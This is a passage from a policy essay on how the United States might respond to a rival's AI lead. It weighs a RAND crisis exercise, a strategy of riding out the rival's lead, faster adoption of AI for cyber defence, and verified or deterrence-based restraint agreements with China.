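Officials' beliefs about leads could matter as much as how long leads last. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots. Participants advised the US president after reports that China would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that an American company claimed to have reached it and wanted government support. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage called for a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing normal government procedures. Participants who worried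 more about safety were willing to give up some of the lead for an understanding with China. Participants also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last.

Two Moonshots belongs to RAND's "Day After AGI" series of crisis exercises, which Girven describes as practice for a crisis that has not happened yet. The series also includes Cyber Surprise, which Girven lists among the scenarios for later reports. Two Moonshots is about AGI in general, so its results show how beliefs about a lead affect advice, but not how officials would respond to a sudden advantage in cyber operations alone.

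### Riding out a rival's lead

One alternative is to prepare to survive a period in which the rival is ahead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or restrict the pace of AI development. They draw on the measures that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable.

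This strategy suits software-only uses because the advantage they give probably doesn't last long. If a rival is four months ahead and needs one month to field a new hacking model, the United States has to get through three dangerous months. Offline backups, varied software and practice working by hand would help, and none of them requires a better model than the rival's. Nuclear weapons would still deter the rival from making the most extreme demands.

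Waiting out a rival's lead works less well against theft, since a state that survives the three months doesn't get its secrets back. It would also fail if the lead kept growing, as in RAND's second economic outcome. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy doesn't aim to slow AI development, so it would leave much of the risk of losing control of AI in place unless governments combined it with other measures.

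### Adopting faster without racing

A government can also get more use out of the models it already has by fielding them faster. Once a lead is longer than the fielding time, cutting a month from that time adds as much to the window as gaining a month on the rival. If the Pentagon got a model onto its networks in one month instead of seven, it would gain up to six months of use without training anything new. Racing to gain those six months would mean taking more risks with the AI itself, and a single theft could erase the gain.

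The United States has begun to do this in cyber operations. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House promised to rapidly adopt AI agents for network defence and disruption, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise the think tank ran in July with members of two House committees to explore how to strengthen American cyber defences.

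Fast adoption can serve offense as well as defense. An agent that can disrupt an enemy's network may alarm a rival as much as a new frontier model would, and removing the checks on such agents creates further dangers. A state can most safely start with work such as repairing its own networks, which protects it whether or not it is ahead and gives a rival less reason to panic.

### Agreed restraint

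Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer cooperation to racing because cooperation could also keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage and is less likely to lead to war. States could agree not to build AGI until they know how to control it, or set common rules for safety tests. They would need ways to check that the other side is complying, and penalties that make cheating unattractive. Training the largest models still takes big data centres, which inspectors can find. More efficient algorithms could eventually let a state train dangerous models on ordinary equipment, so inspections may not work forever.

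Software-only uses make an agreement harder to design. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre, but can't easily tell whether an intelligence agency is using an existing model for a new purpose. A treaty that limited the training of new models would still leave both sides free to use their current ones for spying and hacking. But it could keep either side from getting far ahead, which would limit the value of an early advantage.

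Some cooperation doesn't depend on verification. Rendall and colleagues suggest that states share what they learn about keeping AI under control, since no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A government could similarly share safety research while keeping its cyber tools secret, although some of that research might also help the rival build more capable systems.

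States might also try to deter each other from racing. Under a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, each would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, first with covert action and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles. An early lead in hacking would make the threat of cyberattack more credible. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI may make the projects much harder to hack. If cyberattacks stopped working, only the missiles would be left, and a mistake about what was happening inside one data centre could start a war.
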